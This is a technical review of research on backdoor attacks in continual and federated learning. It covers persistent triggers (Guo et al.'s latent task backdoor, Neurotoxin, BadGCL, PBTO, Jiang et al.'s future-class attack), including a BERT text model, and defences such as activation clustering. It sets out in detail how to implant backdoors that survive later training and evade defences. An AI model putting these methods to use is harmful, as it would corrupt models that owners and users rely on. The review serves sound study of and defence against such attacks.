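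Isolation of this kind keeps a backdoor from spreading but doesn't remove it from the task where it started. Lin, Ye and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* that a method that gives each task its own module and then freezes that module may also freeze a backdoor inside it. Later training doesn't change the frozen module, so it can't erase the backdoor.

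### Sixty poisoned images

Zhong and colleagues repeated the domain- and class-incremental experiments with six poison ratios from 0.1% to 5%. The attack worked consistently on most learners at ratios above 1%, and every learner still lost some accuracy at 0.1%. In one 0.1% test, the attacker altered 60 of the first task's 60,000 training images, and the network then trained on nine clean tasks. EWC's average accuracy on triggered images from all ten tasks was 14.48%, about 80 points below its accuracy without an attack.

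The study counted any wrong answer as a success, so these figures show lost accuracy more clearly than they show the attacker's control over the answers. An accuracy of 14.48% could mean that EWC gave almost every triggered image the attacker's label, or that it spread its answers across the ten digits, since guessing would score 10%. An attacker who wants a stop sign read as a speed limit needs the first. In 2022, Umer and Polikar measured how often triggered images received the attacker's chosen label, and found rates of 98% to 100% on photographs of house numbers and on CIFAR-10. But those networks had just finished training on the poisoned data, so the results don't show whether an attacker would still have control nine tasks later.

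Part of the damage could also come from the checkerboard itself. The corners of an ordinary MNIST image are blank, but shuffling the pixels moves parts of the digit into them. The checkerboard then covers pixels used to recognize the digit, which could cause errors even in a network with no backdoor. Zhong and colleagues ran the right control, testing triggered images on learners that had never been trained on poisoned data, but they plot the results without giving the values. EWC's 80-point loss appears to be measured relative to clean images, so it would include any errors caused by the pattern itself.

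The results for DGR give a rough limit on how much accuracy the checkerboard alone could remove. When the last task was poisoned, accuracy on triggered images from the earlier tasks fell by about 30%, and an unpoisoned DGR would presumably lose no more than that to the same checkerboard. The fall to almost zero after poisoning in the first task must then come mostly from what the network learned. It is less certain that the backdoor spreads backward to earlier tasks, because the checkerboard alone might explain a good part of the 30%. The effect of the poison ratio also points to learning, since the number of images the attacker altered would not change how the checkerboard affects an unpoisoned network.

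### Poisoning several tasks

A learner that trains on many batches of data gives an attacker many chances. If an attacker poisons each of n tasks with probability p, the chance that at least one of them contains poison is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each of ten tasks has a 0.3 probability of being poisoned, all ten stay clean with probability 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.028. Zhong and colleagues therefore give a 97.17% chance that the attacker compromises the learner, compared with 30% for a model trained once. On average, three of the ten tasks contain poison.

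The formula assumes that the tasks' chances of being poisoned are independent. That might be reasonable if ten unconnected institutions supply the data. If it all comes from one supplier, who is either honest or not, the chance stays at 30% however many tasks there are. The formula also counts a learner as compromised even if later training erased the backdoor. If a backdoor lasts for only two tasks after the one that introduced it, only poison in the last three tasks matters at the end, and the chance is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%.

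To test an attack of this kind, Zhong and colleagues poisoned the second, fifth and eighth tasks at 1% each. On the four learners they tried, this did at least as much damage as poisoning a single task at 5%. Each poisoned task contained 80% fewer altered images, which makes them harder to notice, but the total was only 40% lower, at 1,800 images instead of 3,000.

The attacker can also split the trigger across tasks. In another test, each poisoned task contained only two rows of the checkerboard. The full checkerboard still activated the backdoor after training, although it had never appeared in the training data. A defender who found one fragment would know only part of the trigger.

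### Weaker effects on photographs

The same attacks had weaker effects on photographs than on MNIST, though the backdoor still spread in both directions and dividing the trigger still worked. In class-incremental tests, Zhong and colleagues tried DGR, iCaRL, ER and a more advanced form of generative replay on split CIFAR-10, with five tasks. They also tested the more advanced generative replay on split CIFAR-100, with ten tasks.

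They attribute this to the learners forgetting the backdoor along with everything else, since current learners remember little of a long sequence of photographs. They predict that better learners will be more vulnerable.

The measure of damage may also explain part of the difference. If a learner already misclassifies most images from its first task, a trigger can't reduce its accuracy by much, even if it gives every triggered image the attacker's label.

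### Finding the poison after each task

Zhong and colleagues also tested activation clustering, a defence that looks for poisoned images by how the network processes them. A network may label both a real zero and a triggered seven as "zero", but it relies on different features in each, so its hidden units respond differently to the two images.

After each task, the defender groups the training images by the label the network gives them and records the activity of the next-to-last hidden layer for each image. A statistical method reduces each record to two numbers, and a clustering algorithm splits each group into two parts. A clean group should not separate well. If a group separates clearly and one part contains about as many images as the defender expects to be poisoned, that part is probably the poison. The defender then corrects the labels of those images and fine-tunes the network on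 them, which teaches it to ignore the trigger.

In the reported test, the attacker poisoned 3,000 images in the tenth task of a DGR learner. The group for the digit zero split most clearly in two, and the defence flagged the 3,021 images in its suspicious half. Of these, 2,896 were poisoned, or 96.5% of all the poisoned images, and 125 were clean. Averaging the flagged images also revealed the checkerboard.

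It missed 104 poisoned images, or 0.17% of the training set, more than the 0.1% that was enough to damage EWC. The relabelled images should counteract them, since almost 2,900 triggered digits now have correct labels. But this was an easy case for the defender, with a high poison ratio and a complete trigger. The defender also has to know roughly how much poison to expect in order to recognize the suspicious half by its size, and 60 images would be much harder to pick out than 3,000. Timing is also a problem for DGR, because the generator has already trained on the poison by the time the defender finds it. Correcting the classifier alone could leave a generator that still draws checkerboards.

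Lin and colleagues use a similar idea but filter the data before the network trains on them. They compute features with a fixed pre-trained model and divide each class into two clusters. They treat the more compact cluster as suspicious because they assume that images sharing a trigger look more alike than ordinary images of a class. The method doesn't require an estimate of the poison ratio. They then relabel the suspicious images and keep those whose labels seem reliable, so that the learner doesn't lose too much useful data.

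### Later tests of the claim

These studies date from 2020 to 2023, when most tests used digits and small networks. More recent results only partly support the prediction that better memory makes a learner more vulnerable. Lin and colleagues tested DER, a replay method that stores old images and the network's earlier outputs. In their tests, any task's data may be poisoned. The table shows, in percent, DER's accuracy after training on clean data and the attack success rate (ASR) of BadNets, which pastes a simple patch onto images.

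| Dataset | Accuracy after clean training | BadNets ASR |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96 | 13 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 68 | 28 |
| CIFAR-100 | 43 | 45 |

ASR was lowest on the dataset where DER performed best, contrary to the prediction. This doesn't refute the prediction, because the datasets also differ in other ways and each figure comes from a single run. But high accuracy on old tasks doesn't guarantee that a simple backdoor will work.

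*BadGCL* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the drift experiments, tested persistence more directly. Its learners classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations, and gain two new classes with each task. The attacker poisons only the first task, and up to 34 clean tasks follow. All the learners in the main results had some protection against forgetting, mostly replay.

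Eight ordinary graph backdoors ended with an attack success rate of 47% to 69% in the task-incremental setting and only 3% to 7% in the class-incremental setting. Even the higher figures may mean little, because the task label narrows the choice to two classes and random guessing could reach about 50%.

The low class-incremental figures are also inconclusive, because the poisoned learners had forgotten much of their clean knowledge too. On one dataset, a replay learner averaged 78% accuracy without poison and between 14% and 19% with an ordinary backdoor. This fits Zhong and colleagues' explanation of their CIFAR results, that a network that forgets its old tasks also forgets the backdoor. These figures don't show what would happen to an ordinary backdoor in a learner that kept its clean accuracy.

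*BadGCL* also presents an attack that lasted. The attacker controls how the network trains on the first task and designs the trigger so that learning it changes the weights in much the same direction as learning the clean task. In the task-incremental setting, the attack's ASR was still at least 97% after the last task, and the learners' clean accuracy stayed within about three points of normal. Ordinary backdoors had faded in the same learners with the same protection, so the difference came from how the attacker designed and planted the trigger.

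## The view that survival depends on how the backdoor was implanted

Before the graph experiments, Guo and colleagues argued that a backdoor's survival depends on how the attacker implants it. As a network keeps learning, some weights change a lot and others hardly change. A backdoor that depends on the changing weights should soon stop working, while one stored in the stable weights could last through many updates.

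### Hiding a backdoor in quiet weights

An early version of this idea comes from research on federated learning. An attacker who controls one device can send poisoned changes to the shared model for a while, but honest devices go on training after the attacker leaves. Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Neurotoxin*, explain why backdoors then fade with a toy case in which the backdoor depends on a single weight. If honest devices also use that weight, any later update may overwrite it. Suppose each round has an independent chance q of doing so. The backdoor survives t rounds with probability

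(1 − q)ᵗ

This falls to about half after 14 rounds if q is 5%, and after 69 rounds if q is 1%. An attacker can therefore make a backdoor last much longer by choosing weights that honest devices seldom change.

Neurotoxin bases this choice on the previous round. A small number of weights account for most of the size of a typical update, so the attacker identifies the weights that changed most and trains the backdoor without changing them. This assumes that honest devices will keep changing mostly the same weights. Excluding more weights also makes the backdoor harder to learn, and the method helped only when the excluded share was small.

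The main test used a model that predicts the next word in Reddit posts, with a backdoor that gave certain phrases an insulting ending. After the attacker left, an ordinary backdoor stayed above 50% accuracy for 11 rounds, and one implanted with Neurotoxin did so for 67. The ordinary backdoor stopped working altogether after 24 rounds, while the Neurotoxin backdoor still worked some of the time after 170. Zhang and colleagues report that Neurotoxin made backdoors last two to five times as long in most cases across ten language and image tasks.

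Shortening the trigger gives better evidence about the cause. When the trigger was cut from three words to a single common word, the ordinary backdoor lasted 32 rounds instead of 78, while Neurotoxin lasted 122 instead of 123. Honest users type common words all the time, so their devices keep changing the weights that process those words, and a backdoor that avoids these weights is weakened much less.

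Neurotoxin was also more sensitive to random noise, as the explanation predicts. When the server added a little noise to every weight, the ordinary backdoor's lifespan fell from 17 rounds to 13 and Neurotoxin's from 70 to 41. The noise affected Neurotoxin more because it moved weights that honest training would mostly have left alone, while honest training was already disturbing the weights behind the ordinary backdoor.

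How much damage a given change does depends on the curvature of the backdoor's loss. If the loss is near its minimum and later training shifts the weights by a small amount δ, the loss rises by approximately

½ δᵀHδ

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes the curvature. If the shifts are random and independent, with variance s² for each weight, the expected rise is ½s² times the trace of H, the sum of its diagonal entries. Zhang and colleagues found a smaller trace for Neurotoxin than for the ordinary backdoor on CIFAR-10, so random shifts of the same size should damage the Neurotoxin backdoor less. Honest clients' updates aren't random, but the smaller trace is consistent with Neurotoxin's longer lifespan.

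An attacker can also aim for low curvature directly. Pham and colleagues, in *Flatness-Aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors*, divide the attack into two tasks. The first trains a backdoored model. The second uses continual-learning principles, which protect against forgetting, to move the model to a flatter region of the loss, where fine-tuning does less damage to the backdoor. The attacker completes both tasks before the owner updates the model.

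Neurotoxin only slows a backdoor's fading, as the later federated experiment with departing attackers showed. Zhang and colleagues tested it with plain averaging of the devices' updates, which doesn't protect old knowledge. Their results show that location affects how fast a backdoor fades, but not how it interacts with EWC or replay.

### How far weights move between tasks

In continual learning, the data change from one task to the next, so the weights that change little may also differ between tasks. Guo and colleagues first measured how much the weights change. They trained a network with three hidden layers on the five split MNIST tasks, using SI, EWC, XdG, LwF, DGR and A-GEM, and repeated each experiment ten times. After each task, they compared the weights with those after the previous task, then combined the changes in all the layers into one score for each method.

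EWC scored 3.93 for weight change and A-GEM scored 9.52. The regularization-based methods moved the weights less than the two replay methods did. Guo and colleagues, who count XdG as regularization-based, attribute this to the penalty on changing important weights, but LwF and XdG have no such penalty, so it can't explain their lower scores. The score also allows changes in opposite directions to cancel out, and it isn't adjusted for the size of the weights. It ranks the methods roughly but doesn't measure how much change a trigger would survive.

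The layer that changed most also differed between methods. It was the third layer under EWC, the first under LwF and the second under A-GEM. The EWC result is what one might expect, since early layers of an image network usually detect simple features such as edges and could stay stable while later layers adapt. Given the differences between methods, no single layer would be a safe place for a trigger under all of them.

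The results for individual neurons were clearer. Guo and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on the first split CIFAR-10 task and used Fisher importance to select 200 neurons that mattered for that task. They selected another 200 at random, then trained the network on four more tasks with A-GEM. The weights of the important neurons changed by 0.05 on average, and those of the random neurons by 0.36. An appendix gives averages of 0.30 and 0.90 for what appears to be the same experiment, without explaining the difference. The random neurons' weights changed about seven times as much as the important neurons' by the first set of figures, and three times as much by the second.

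A-GEM doesn't penalize changes to particular weights, yet a network trained with it leaves its most important neurons alone. Guo and colleagues suggest that this is because each task relies mostly on its own neurons. To test this, they divided the number of neurons that two tasks share by the number used by at least one of them. The highest value for any pair of tasks was 6.4%, which would mean 24 shared neurons if each task used 200.

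Low overlap is weaker evidence of separation than it seems, because two small sets usually overlap very little by chance. If each task's important neurons made up 2% of the network and were independent of those for other tasks, the expected overlap would be only about 1%. An overlap of 6.4% would then be more than chance predicts. But an attacker may not need tasks to be fully separate, as long as later tasks leave most of the chosen weights unchanged.

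These measurements lead Guo and colleagues to look for weights with high Fisher importance, which is computed from squared gradients. This looks like the opposite of Neurotoxin's choice, which is to avoid weights with large gradients on honest data. The two choices make sense under different conditions. In the federated tests, devices keep training on the same task, so a weight with a large gradient now will probably move again soon. In a sequence of distinct tasks, a weight that matters for the first may not move much later, either because other tasks don't use it or because a method like EWC holds it in place. Guo and colleagues' choice could be a bad one if later tasks rely on the same features as the first and nothing holds the old weights in place.

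### Two ways to implant a persistent backdoor

Guo and colleagues built two attacks, which they presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. The blind task backdoor is the attack through shared training code, which changes the loss to:

ℓ_blind = L(θ(x), y) + λ L(θ(x⁺), y⁺)

The first term measures the error on clean inputs x with correct labels y. The second measures the error on triggered inputs x⁺ with the attacker's label y⁺. Triggered images are rare, so the factor λ gives them more weight. The code also limits how much the combined loss on each earlier task may rise while the network learns a new one.

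This limit protects both the clean task and the backdoor from being forgotten, so the attack doesn't depend on the protection the developer chooses. Its success under EWC or replay is therefore weak evidence that those methods preserve triggers.

The latent task backdoor, in which the attacker controls only one task, is a better test of persistence. Its loss puts the backdoor first:

ℓ_latent = L(θ(x⁺), y⁺) + max(0, L(θ(x), y) − ε)

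Only the part of the clean loss above a tolerance ε counts. If ε is 0.1, a clean loss of 0.08 adds nothing and a clean loss of 0.25 adds 0.15. Once the network does the clean task well enough, training concentrates on the trigger.

The attacker wants to store the trigger in weights that later tasks won't change, but can't observe those tasks. The attacker can instead choose weights with high Fisher importance on the task they control, and Guo and colleagues report that the important neurons overlap considerably with the stable ones. EWC uses the same quantity to decide which weights to protect from change, so an owner who trains with EWC would most strongly protect a trigger stored in the most important weights.

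### Results across six learners

Guo and colleagues tested each attack in all 36 combinations of six learning methods, two networks and three datasets. The networks were a five-layer convolutional network and ResNet-18, and the datasets were split MNIST, permuted MNIST and split CIFAR-10. In the main tests, the attacker poisoned the first task and used a small square as the trigger. The latent attack's success rate ranged from 82% to 95% and was at least 90% in 26 combinations. The blind attack's success rate ranged from 85% to 99%.

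The table shows results for the latent attack on ResNet-18, rounded to whole percentages.

| Learner | Permuted MNIST, accuracy without attack | Permuted MNIST, accuracy after attack | Permuted MNIST, ASR | Split CIFAR-10, accuracy after attack | Split CIFAR-10, ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SI | 87 | 86 | 93 | 80 | 90 |
| EWC | 92 | 88 | 89 | 82 | 90 |
| XdG | 84 | 79 | 92 | 78 | 82 |
| LwF | 93 | 91 | 93 | 83 | 90 |
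| DGR | 37 | 35 | 91 | 63 | 89 |
| A-GEM | 89 | 85 | 85 | 88 | 93 |

The attack success rate differed little between continual-learning methods that hold weights in place and those that don't. On ResNet-18, it averaged 90.8% for regularization-based methods and 89.4% for replay methods, although replay moved the weights more. Guo and colleagues had allowed for this movement by spreading the trigger over more of the important neurons under replay, so the similar averages don't show that weight movement has no effect on the backdoor's survival.

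They describe the loss of clean accuracy as minimal, but it was sometimes easy to notice. On split MNIST, the convolutional network's clean accuracy with EWC fell from 100% to 91% after the latent attack, but only to 98% after the blind attack. Split MNIST is so easy that an owner would expect a near-perfect score, so 91% would look suspicious.

The attacker can start poisoning after the first task. In a separate experiment, Guo and colleagues started the latent attack at different points in the sequence, using EWC and A-GEM on the two MNIST datasets. ASR stayed between 81% and 99%. The fastest decline on permuted MNIST was just under 1.4 points per task, with EWC. If that rate continued, an ASR of 95% would take more than 30 tasks to fall below 50%, but none of these sequences had more than ten.

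Backdoors with less regular triggers also persisted. Replacing the fixed square with one whose pixels and position were random lowered ASR by two points under DGR and five under LwF. Guo and colleagues then photographed objects with an orange ball nearby and used the ball as the trigger. The attack succeeded 82% of the time under DGR and 86% under LwF, even though the ball's size and position varied.

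They also tested a BERT language model that learned to sort newsgroup posts into ten pairs of topics under XdG. The trigger was the name of a baseball player, Ray Lankford, and the attacker wanted the model to classify hockey posts as baseball. ASR averaged 93.4% and was lowest, at 85%, after the final task. But a baseball player's name is real evidence that a post is about baseball, so an unpoisoned model might make some of the same mistakes. XdG also shields the first task from much of the later training, so this experiment is an easy test of persistence.

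### Ordinary triggers and random neurons

On split CIFAR-10, Guo and colleagues compared their attacks with three others: BadNets, a dynamic attack that varies its trigger from image to image, and a clean-label attack that adds a faint pattern without changing any labels. The table gives the average ASR over the five tasks with ResNet-18 and LwF.

| Attack | Average ASR (%) |
|---|---|
| Blind task backdoor | 92 |
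| Latent task backdoor | 90 |
| BadNets | 75 |
| Dynamic trigger | 74 |
| Clean-label trigger | 73 |

The averages understate the difference at the end of the sequence because they include results from just after the attacker implanted each backdoor. For example, a backdoor that fell steadily from 95% after the first task to 55% after the fifth would average 75%, even though 55% is hardly better than guessing when each task has two classes. Guo and colleagues report that the three ordinary attacks became substantially less effective as training continued, under both LwF and DGR.

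They also mapped which parts of one triggered image most influenced the classification. Under DGR, the dog's face replaced the BadNets trigger as the main influence at the third task, and the network then recognized the dog correctly. The clean-label trigger failed at the second task and the dynamic trigger at the fourth. With the latent attack, the corner containing the trigger remained the most influential region through all five tasks. One image isn't enough to tell how typical these changes are, but they match the direction of the averages.

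Ordinary triggers faded even in learners designed to retain earlier tasks, which is evidence against the idea that any such learner will also retain a backdoor. LwF preserved the clean tasks well enough to reach over 80% accuracy, but the ordinary triggers still faded, probably because its penalty covers only clean images. DGR's generator could in principle have kept reproducing the triggers, as it did with Zhong and colleagues' checkerboard, but it may generate photographs too poorly to do so.

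The comparison doesn't isolate location, though. A BadNets attacker only alters training data, while the latent attacker also controls the loss and edits weights directly. Any of these advantages might explain why the latent backdoor lasted.

Guo and colleagues ran a more controlled test, changing only whether the attack stored the trigger in the important neurons or in random ones. They attacked the first split CIFAR-10 task on a ResNet-18 trained with A-GEM, and repeated the experiment 20 times with different random seeds. The loss on triggered images stayed low through all five tasks with the important neurons, but with random neurons it rose sharply from the second task onward and the attack failed.

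This is the best evidence that location matters. Replay of poisoned images probably doesn't explain the difference, because any triggered images from the first task in A-GEM's buffer would have been there in both versions, and the version with random neurons still failed.

However, the test can't separate stability from importance, because the chosen neurons both changed little and strongly influenced the network's answers in the first task. A-GEM removes any part of an update that conflicts with the stored examples, which may protect whatever depends on those influential neurons. A third version with stable but unimportant neurons would show whether stability is enough. The experiment also covered only one learning method, and the same choice of neurons might matter less with another.

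### A backdoor that outlasts the task

The DGR results show that a backdoor can keep working after the network has lost much of what its owner wanted it to learn. On permuted MNIST, after the latent attack, clean accuracy was 35% with ResNet-18 and 26% with the convolutional network, while ASR was 91% on both. Without the attack, DGR's accuracy on these networks was only 37% and 22%, so the attack didn't cause the low accuracy.

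The backdoor could last longer because it is a much simpler rule. Recognizing shuffled digits takes a separate combination of features for each of ten classes, and the combinations change with every task, while the backdoor only has to link one pattern in one place to one label. A generator that draws poor digits might still preserve that link, or later training might not change the weights that store it. This weakens Zhong and colleagues' suggestion that learners forget backdoors on photographs because they forget everything else, since a learner can forget the clean task and still keep a well-placed backdoor.

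A high ASR in a damaged network needs a control, though. A network that gave the attacker's label to every image would have an ASR of 100% without responding to the trigger, and its accuracy on ten balanced classes would be 10%. DGR's 35% accuracy rules out that case, but the network might still give the attacker's label too often to images from tasks it has forgotten. Comparing how often it gives that label with and without the trigger would show how much of the 91% ASR comes from the backdoor.

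### Which inputs the success rate covers

These figures measure persistence only if ASR after later tasks is calculated on triggered images from the task the attacker poisoned. Success on triggered images from a later task would show that the backdoor had spread to that task. Guo and colleagues don't define the test inputs, and the public record for the paper's artifact describes its contents only as code and one dataset.

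The text experiment supports the first meaning. Its backdoor makes the model classify hockey posts as baseball posts, and both topics must belong to the poisoned task, so an ASR measured after the tenth task would come from testing on hockey posts again. The attention maps also use the same image after each task. However, Guo and colleagues describe high success "in all future tasks", which could refer to images from those tasks.

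The image experiments don't settle the question because the descriptions of the first CIFAR-10 task are inconsistent. The task contains airplanes and cars in the test with random triggers, but in the test with the orange ball it includes birds, cars and dogs that the attacker wants the network to label as cats, which is too many classes for a two-class task. The attention maps also show a dog that the network labels as a cat after the first task, which would be impossible if the network were choosing only between airplane and car.

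The choice matters because guessing between two classes succeeds about half the time. If the test also included images that belong to the attacker's chosen class, even a perfect, unpoisoned classifier would have an ASR of 50% on a balanced set. An ASR of 90% is well above 50% either way, but the 73% to 75% averages for ordinary triggers are much weaker evidence of a working backdoor than they would be with ten classes.

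For split MNIST, Guo and colleagues put their black square in the bottom right corner, which is normally already black in MNIST images. The square would then leave most images unchanged, so a network couldn't tell them from clean ones. They may have inverted or rescaled the images first, which would make the square visible. Until that is confirmed, the results on permuted MNIST and CIFAR-10 are safer evidence, since a black square covers informative pixels there.

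### How much access the attacker needs

Guo and colleagues describe their attacks as needing minimal influence, but both require far more access than the ability to add images to a dataset. A hospital that only contributes a few mislabelled scans couldn't carry out either attack. Guo and colleagues also report that the latent attack evaded two defences, SentiNet and I-BAU.

The attacker in Neurotoxin needs less, since one compromised device sending poisoned updates is enough. In a test with 100 devices per round, 150 of 300,000 updates came from the attacker, and the backdoor lasted 154 rounds after the attack ended, compared with 56 for the ordinary version. But this attacker can still see the shared model's updates and choose which weights to change. Someone who only supplies data can indirectly influence which weights change by designing the trigger.

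The persistent graph attack in *BadGCL* works partly in this way. Li and colleagues train a clean network on the first task, then hold its weights fixed while they adjust the trigger, a small group of extra nodes attached to the node that the attacker wants the network to misclassify. They optimize the extra nodes' features and connections to align the backdoor's gradient with the clean task's, and to keep the trigger's effect steady as information passes through the graph. They train the network on poisoned data only after this optimization. Cui and colleagues use a related gradient-aligned trigger against language models.

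This approach relies on a connection between the backdoor and the clean task, so the attacker doesn't need to know exactly which weights will stay unchanged. Guo and colleagues' latent attack depends more directly on stable neurons, and they demonstrated it only with the task identity given and at most ten tasks. When the label separates the tasks, the network can use different neurons for each without comparing their classes. Training is more likely to change old neurons when the network must choose among all its classes, and *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Class-Incremental Learning via Structural Invariant Anchoring* disputes that the important ones stay stable in that setting.

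## Whether backdoors survive when new classes are added

Guo and colleagues tested their latent attack only on networks that were given the task label. Class-incremental learning is harder for both the network and the backdoor, because the attacker's target class has to outscore classes that didn't exist when the attacker planted the backdoor.

### Old and new classes in one output layer

A classifier computes a number for each class, called a logit, and picks the class with the highest one. Suppose a black square makes a network label airplanes as cars. For one airplane image with the square, the logits are 5 for airplane and 8 for car. The owner then trains the network to recognize birds and cats as well, and the same image now gets 1 for airplane, 4 for car and 6 for bird.

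If the image is known to belong to the first task, the network compares only airplane and car, and the attack still works. The attack fails when the network chooses among all four classes, because it predicts "bird". The difference between the car and airplane scores is the same as before, so the backdoor is still in the network.

Training on new classes tends to produce this result. For a single image, the gradient of the usual classification loss with respect to the logit z_j is

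∂L/∂z_j = p_j − y_j

Here p_j is the probability the network gives to class j, and y_j is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. On a picture of a bird, y_j is 0 for "car", so the training step lowers the car logit. If the new data contain no cars, no training example raises it again. The gradient also flows from the old outputs into the neurons that feed them, and can change neurons that were important for recognizing airplanes and cars. Task-incremental training often leaves the old outputs out of the loss, in which case no gradient flows from them.

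Class-incremental learners therefore need to correct a bias toward new classes. End-to-end incremental learning (EEIL) stores a fixed number of old images, adds outputs for the new classes and trains on old and new images together. Its loss is

L = L_c + βL_d

L_c measures classification error on all the images. L_d is a distillation term that keeps the network's outputs on the old images close to what they were, and β sets its weight. Each old class still has far fewer images than a new one. If the owner stores 2,000 images from nine CIFAR-10 classes, each of those classes has about 220, while the tenth has 5,000. EEIL therefore finishes each step by fine-tuning on a balanced set of images.

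A backdoor has to survive both rounds of clean training. The balancing round might strengthen a backdoor that targets an old class, because it should raise that class's logit again. It might also weaken a backdoor that targets a new class.

### A backdoor aimed at future classes

The competition between classes can also help an attacker. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Incremental Learning, Incremental Backdoor Threats* (2022), consider an attacker who publishes a pre-trained model for others to extend. The attacker controls the original training completely but doesn't know which classes users will add. The attack makes the trigger lower the logits of all existing classes by the same amount, d. This has no effect on the published model's answers, because the probabilities stay the same:

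exp(z_j − d) / Σ_k exp(z_k − d) = exp(z_j) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

For example, if an image of an airplane has logits of 12 for airplane and 4 for car, and the trigger lowers both by 20, they become −8 and −16 and the model still classifies the image as an airplane. When a user adds a bird class, its logit has not been trained to drop in response to the trigger. A bird logit of 0 is enough to make the model classify the image as a bird.

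Jiang and colleagues built two versions of the attack. In the basic version, the attacker first optimizes a 6 × 6 pixel patch so that the model assigns all classes about the same probability when the patch is present. The attacker then fine-tunes the model to lower every logit by 20 in response to the patch, while keeping the logits unchanged on clean images and images with random patches.

The other version puts the backdoor into a single neuron in the last layer before the outputs. The attacker trains this neuron to output 10 when the trigger appears and sets its weight to −5 for every existing class, so an output of 10 lowers each of those classes' logits by 50. The attacker chooses the neuron that is most active on clean images, because a common defence called fine-pruning removes neurons that clean images seldom activate.

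Jiang and colleagues started with ResNet classifiers trained on nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, eight of the ten digits in SVHN (photographs of house numbers) or 38 of the 43 traffic signs in GTSRB. They then added new classes using clean data, either with EEIL, storing 2,000 old images, or by plain fine-tuning on all the old and new data. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in percent.

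| Dataset | Basic attack, fine-tuning | Basic attack, EEIL | Single neuron, fine-tuning | Single neuron, EEIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 80 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| SVHN | 78 | 100 | 96 | 100 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Random patches of the same size had an ASR of at most 2% after fine-tuning and 7% after EEIL, so the models were responding to the particular trigger.

Jiang and colleagues define a success as any wrong answer, but they can't have counted exactly that way. After the basic attack and fine-tuning, the CIFAR-10 model got about 11% of clean images wrong, yet the ASR for random patches was only 1.7%. They may have counted only images that the model assigned to a new class, or left out images that it got wrong even without a patch.

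The basic attack worked better under EEIL, which protects old knowledge, than under plain fine-tuning. But the fine-tuned models trained on all the old clean images, while EEIL used only 2,000. EEIL may also have biased its models more toward new classes, since random patches succeeded more often under it too. Either difference could explain the attack's higher success rate even if EEIL does not protect the backdoor.

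The backdoor was also partly active in the published model. With the basic attack, the model's accuracy on traffic signs fell from 95% to 73% when the trigger was present. A clean model still got 92% of triggered signs right, which suggests that the trigger does little damage by itself, at least before anyone adds new classes.

These experiments extended each model only once, so they did not measure ASR after a second or third step. When several new classes are added, the attacker also can't choose which one triggered images are assigned to. In the single-neuron version, they go to whichever new class has the largest weight from the poisoned neuron. Another step would add outputs with new weights, so the assigned class might change. That would not matter to an attacker who only wants a stop sign misread, but it would to one who wants it read as a particular speed limit.

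### Whether important neurons stay stable

An attacker who wants the trigger to always produce the same prediction has to keep the target class scoring above all others through a series of updates. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Class-Incremental Learning via Structural Invariant Anchoring* (ICML 2026) proposes an attack called PBTO for this purpose. According to the paper, the most advanced existing attack depends on task-critical neurons staying stable, but they don't stay stable in class-incremental learning. This description fits the latent task backdoor, which Lin and colleagues also describe as targeting stable neurons.

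The paper reports that networks in this setting instead preserve old knowledge in "shallow, structurally invariant subspaces". The shallow layers, which are closest to the input, detect simple features that are as useful for recognizing birds as for recognizing airplanes, so training on new classes tends to change them less.

A subspace is a set of directions in the network's internal activity, and it can stay the same while individual neurons change. Suppose two neurons respond to an edge with strengths 3 and 1, and later layers use only their sum. After more training, the strengths are 1 and 3. A backdoor that relied on the first neuron would have lost two-thirds of its signal, but the sum is still 4, so a backdoor that relied on the sum would have kept its full signal.

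The PBTO paper's claim and Guo and colleagues' measurements could both be correct, because Guo and colleagues' network had the task label. The PBTO paper's claim is about networks without that label, where the loss connects old neurons to new classes. The two findings conflict only if we take Guo and colleagues' conclusion to cover continual learning in general, which is how they present it, although their tests were narrower.

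"Stable" may also mean different things in the two papers. Guo and colleagues showed only that important neurons changed less than random ones. If adding classes makes all the weights change much more, the important neurons could still change less than the rest, but too much for a backdoor to survive. Settling the question would require measuring how much the same neurons change in both settings and how much change the backdoor can survive.

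In Guo and colleagues' test of LwF, the first layer changed most, so shallow layers don't always change least. But a layer whose weights change a lot could still contain a stable subspace.

Jiang and colleagues show that a backdoor in a single chosen neuron can survive at least one class-incremental step. They argue that the neuron's weights hardly change because it no longer helps distinguish the old classes. The neuron is therefore not critical to the task in the sense that matters for the latent attack. The size of the weights may also help the backdoor survive, since −5 is probably large enough that small updates make little difference.

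### Optimizing a trigger over a series of models

PBTO's attacker can't see the owner's future tasks, so the attack simulates them. The attacker trains a separate model, called a surrogate, on a sequence of proxy tasks that stand in for the real ones. As the surrogate learns, its weights pass through a series of states, θ_1 to θ_K, which make up its parameter trajectory. The attacker then looks for one trigger, δ, that works on all of them. In outline, this means minimizing a loss of the form

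Σ_k E_x [L(f_k(x + δ), y*)]

Here f_k is the surrogate with weights θ_k, x + δ is an image with the trigger added, and y* is the attacker's chosen label. E_x averages over many images because the same trigger has to work on all of them. PBTO also anchors the network's internal response to the trigger in the shallow layers, where the paper locates the stable subspaces.

Using all the states can lead to a different choice of trigger. Suppose one trigger has losses of 0.1, 1, 2 and 3 on four successive states, while another has a loss of 0.5 on every state. An attacker who looked only at the first state would choose the first trigger. The total losses are 6.1 and 2, so an attacker who used all four states would choose the second. To work on every state, a trigger has to exploit something that the states have in common.

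Other work supports the idea that optimizing against a single state of the model isn't enough. *Improving Sustainability of Adversarial Examples in Class-Incremental Learning* (2025) studies images altered to fool an unpoisoned model. Its method, which aims to keep these images effective as the model gains classes, outperformed the alternatives by an average of 31% after the number of classes had grown ninefold.

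*Anchoring Bias* (2026) uses a similar simulation to attack models that process both images and text. The attacker repeatedly fine-tunes a surrogate on clean data, so the trigger must withstand several rounds of simulated forgetting. According to the paper, earlier backdoors are weak under continual learning because they were optimized on a single fixed model.

The simulation helps only if the surrogate changes in roughly the same way as the owner's model. If the owner adds very different classes or trains with a much higher learning rate, the real model may end up far from every state the attacker simulated. A trigger that works on many clean surrogates might also fool a model that was never poisoned, so a high attack success rate is not enough to show that a backdoor survived.

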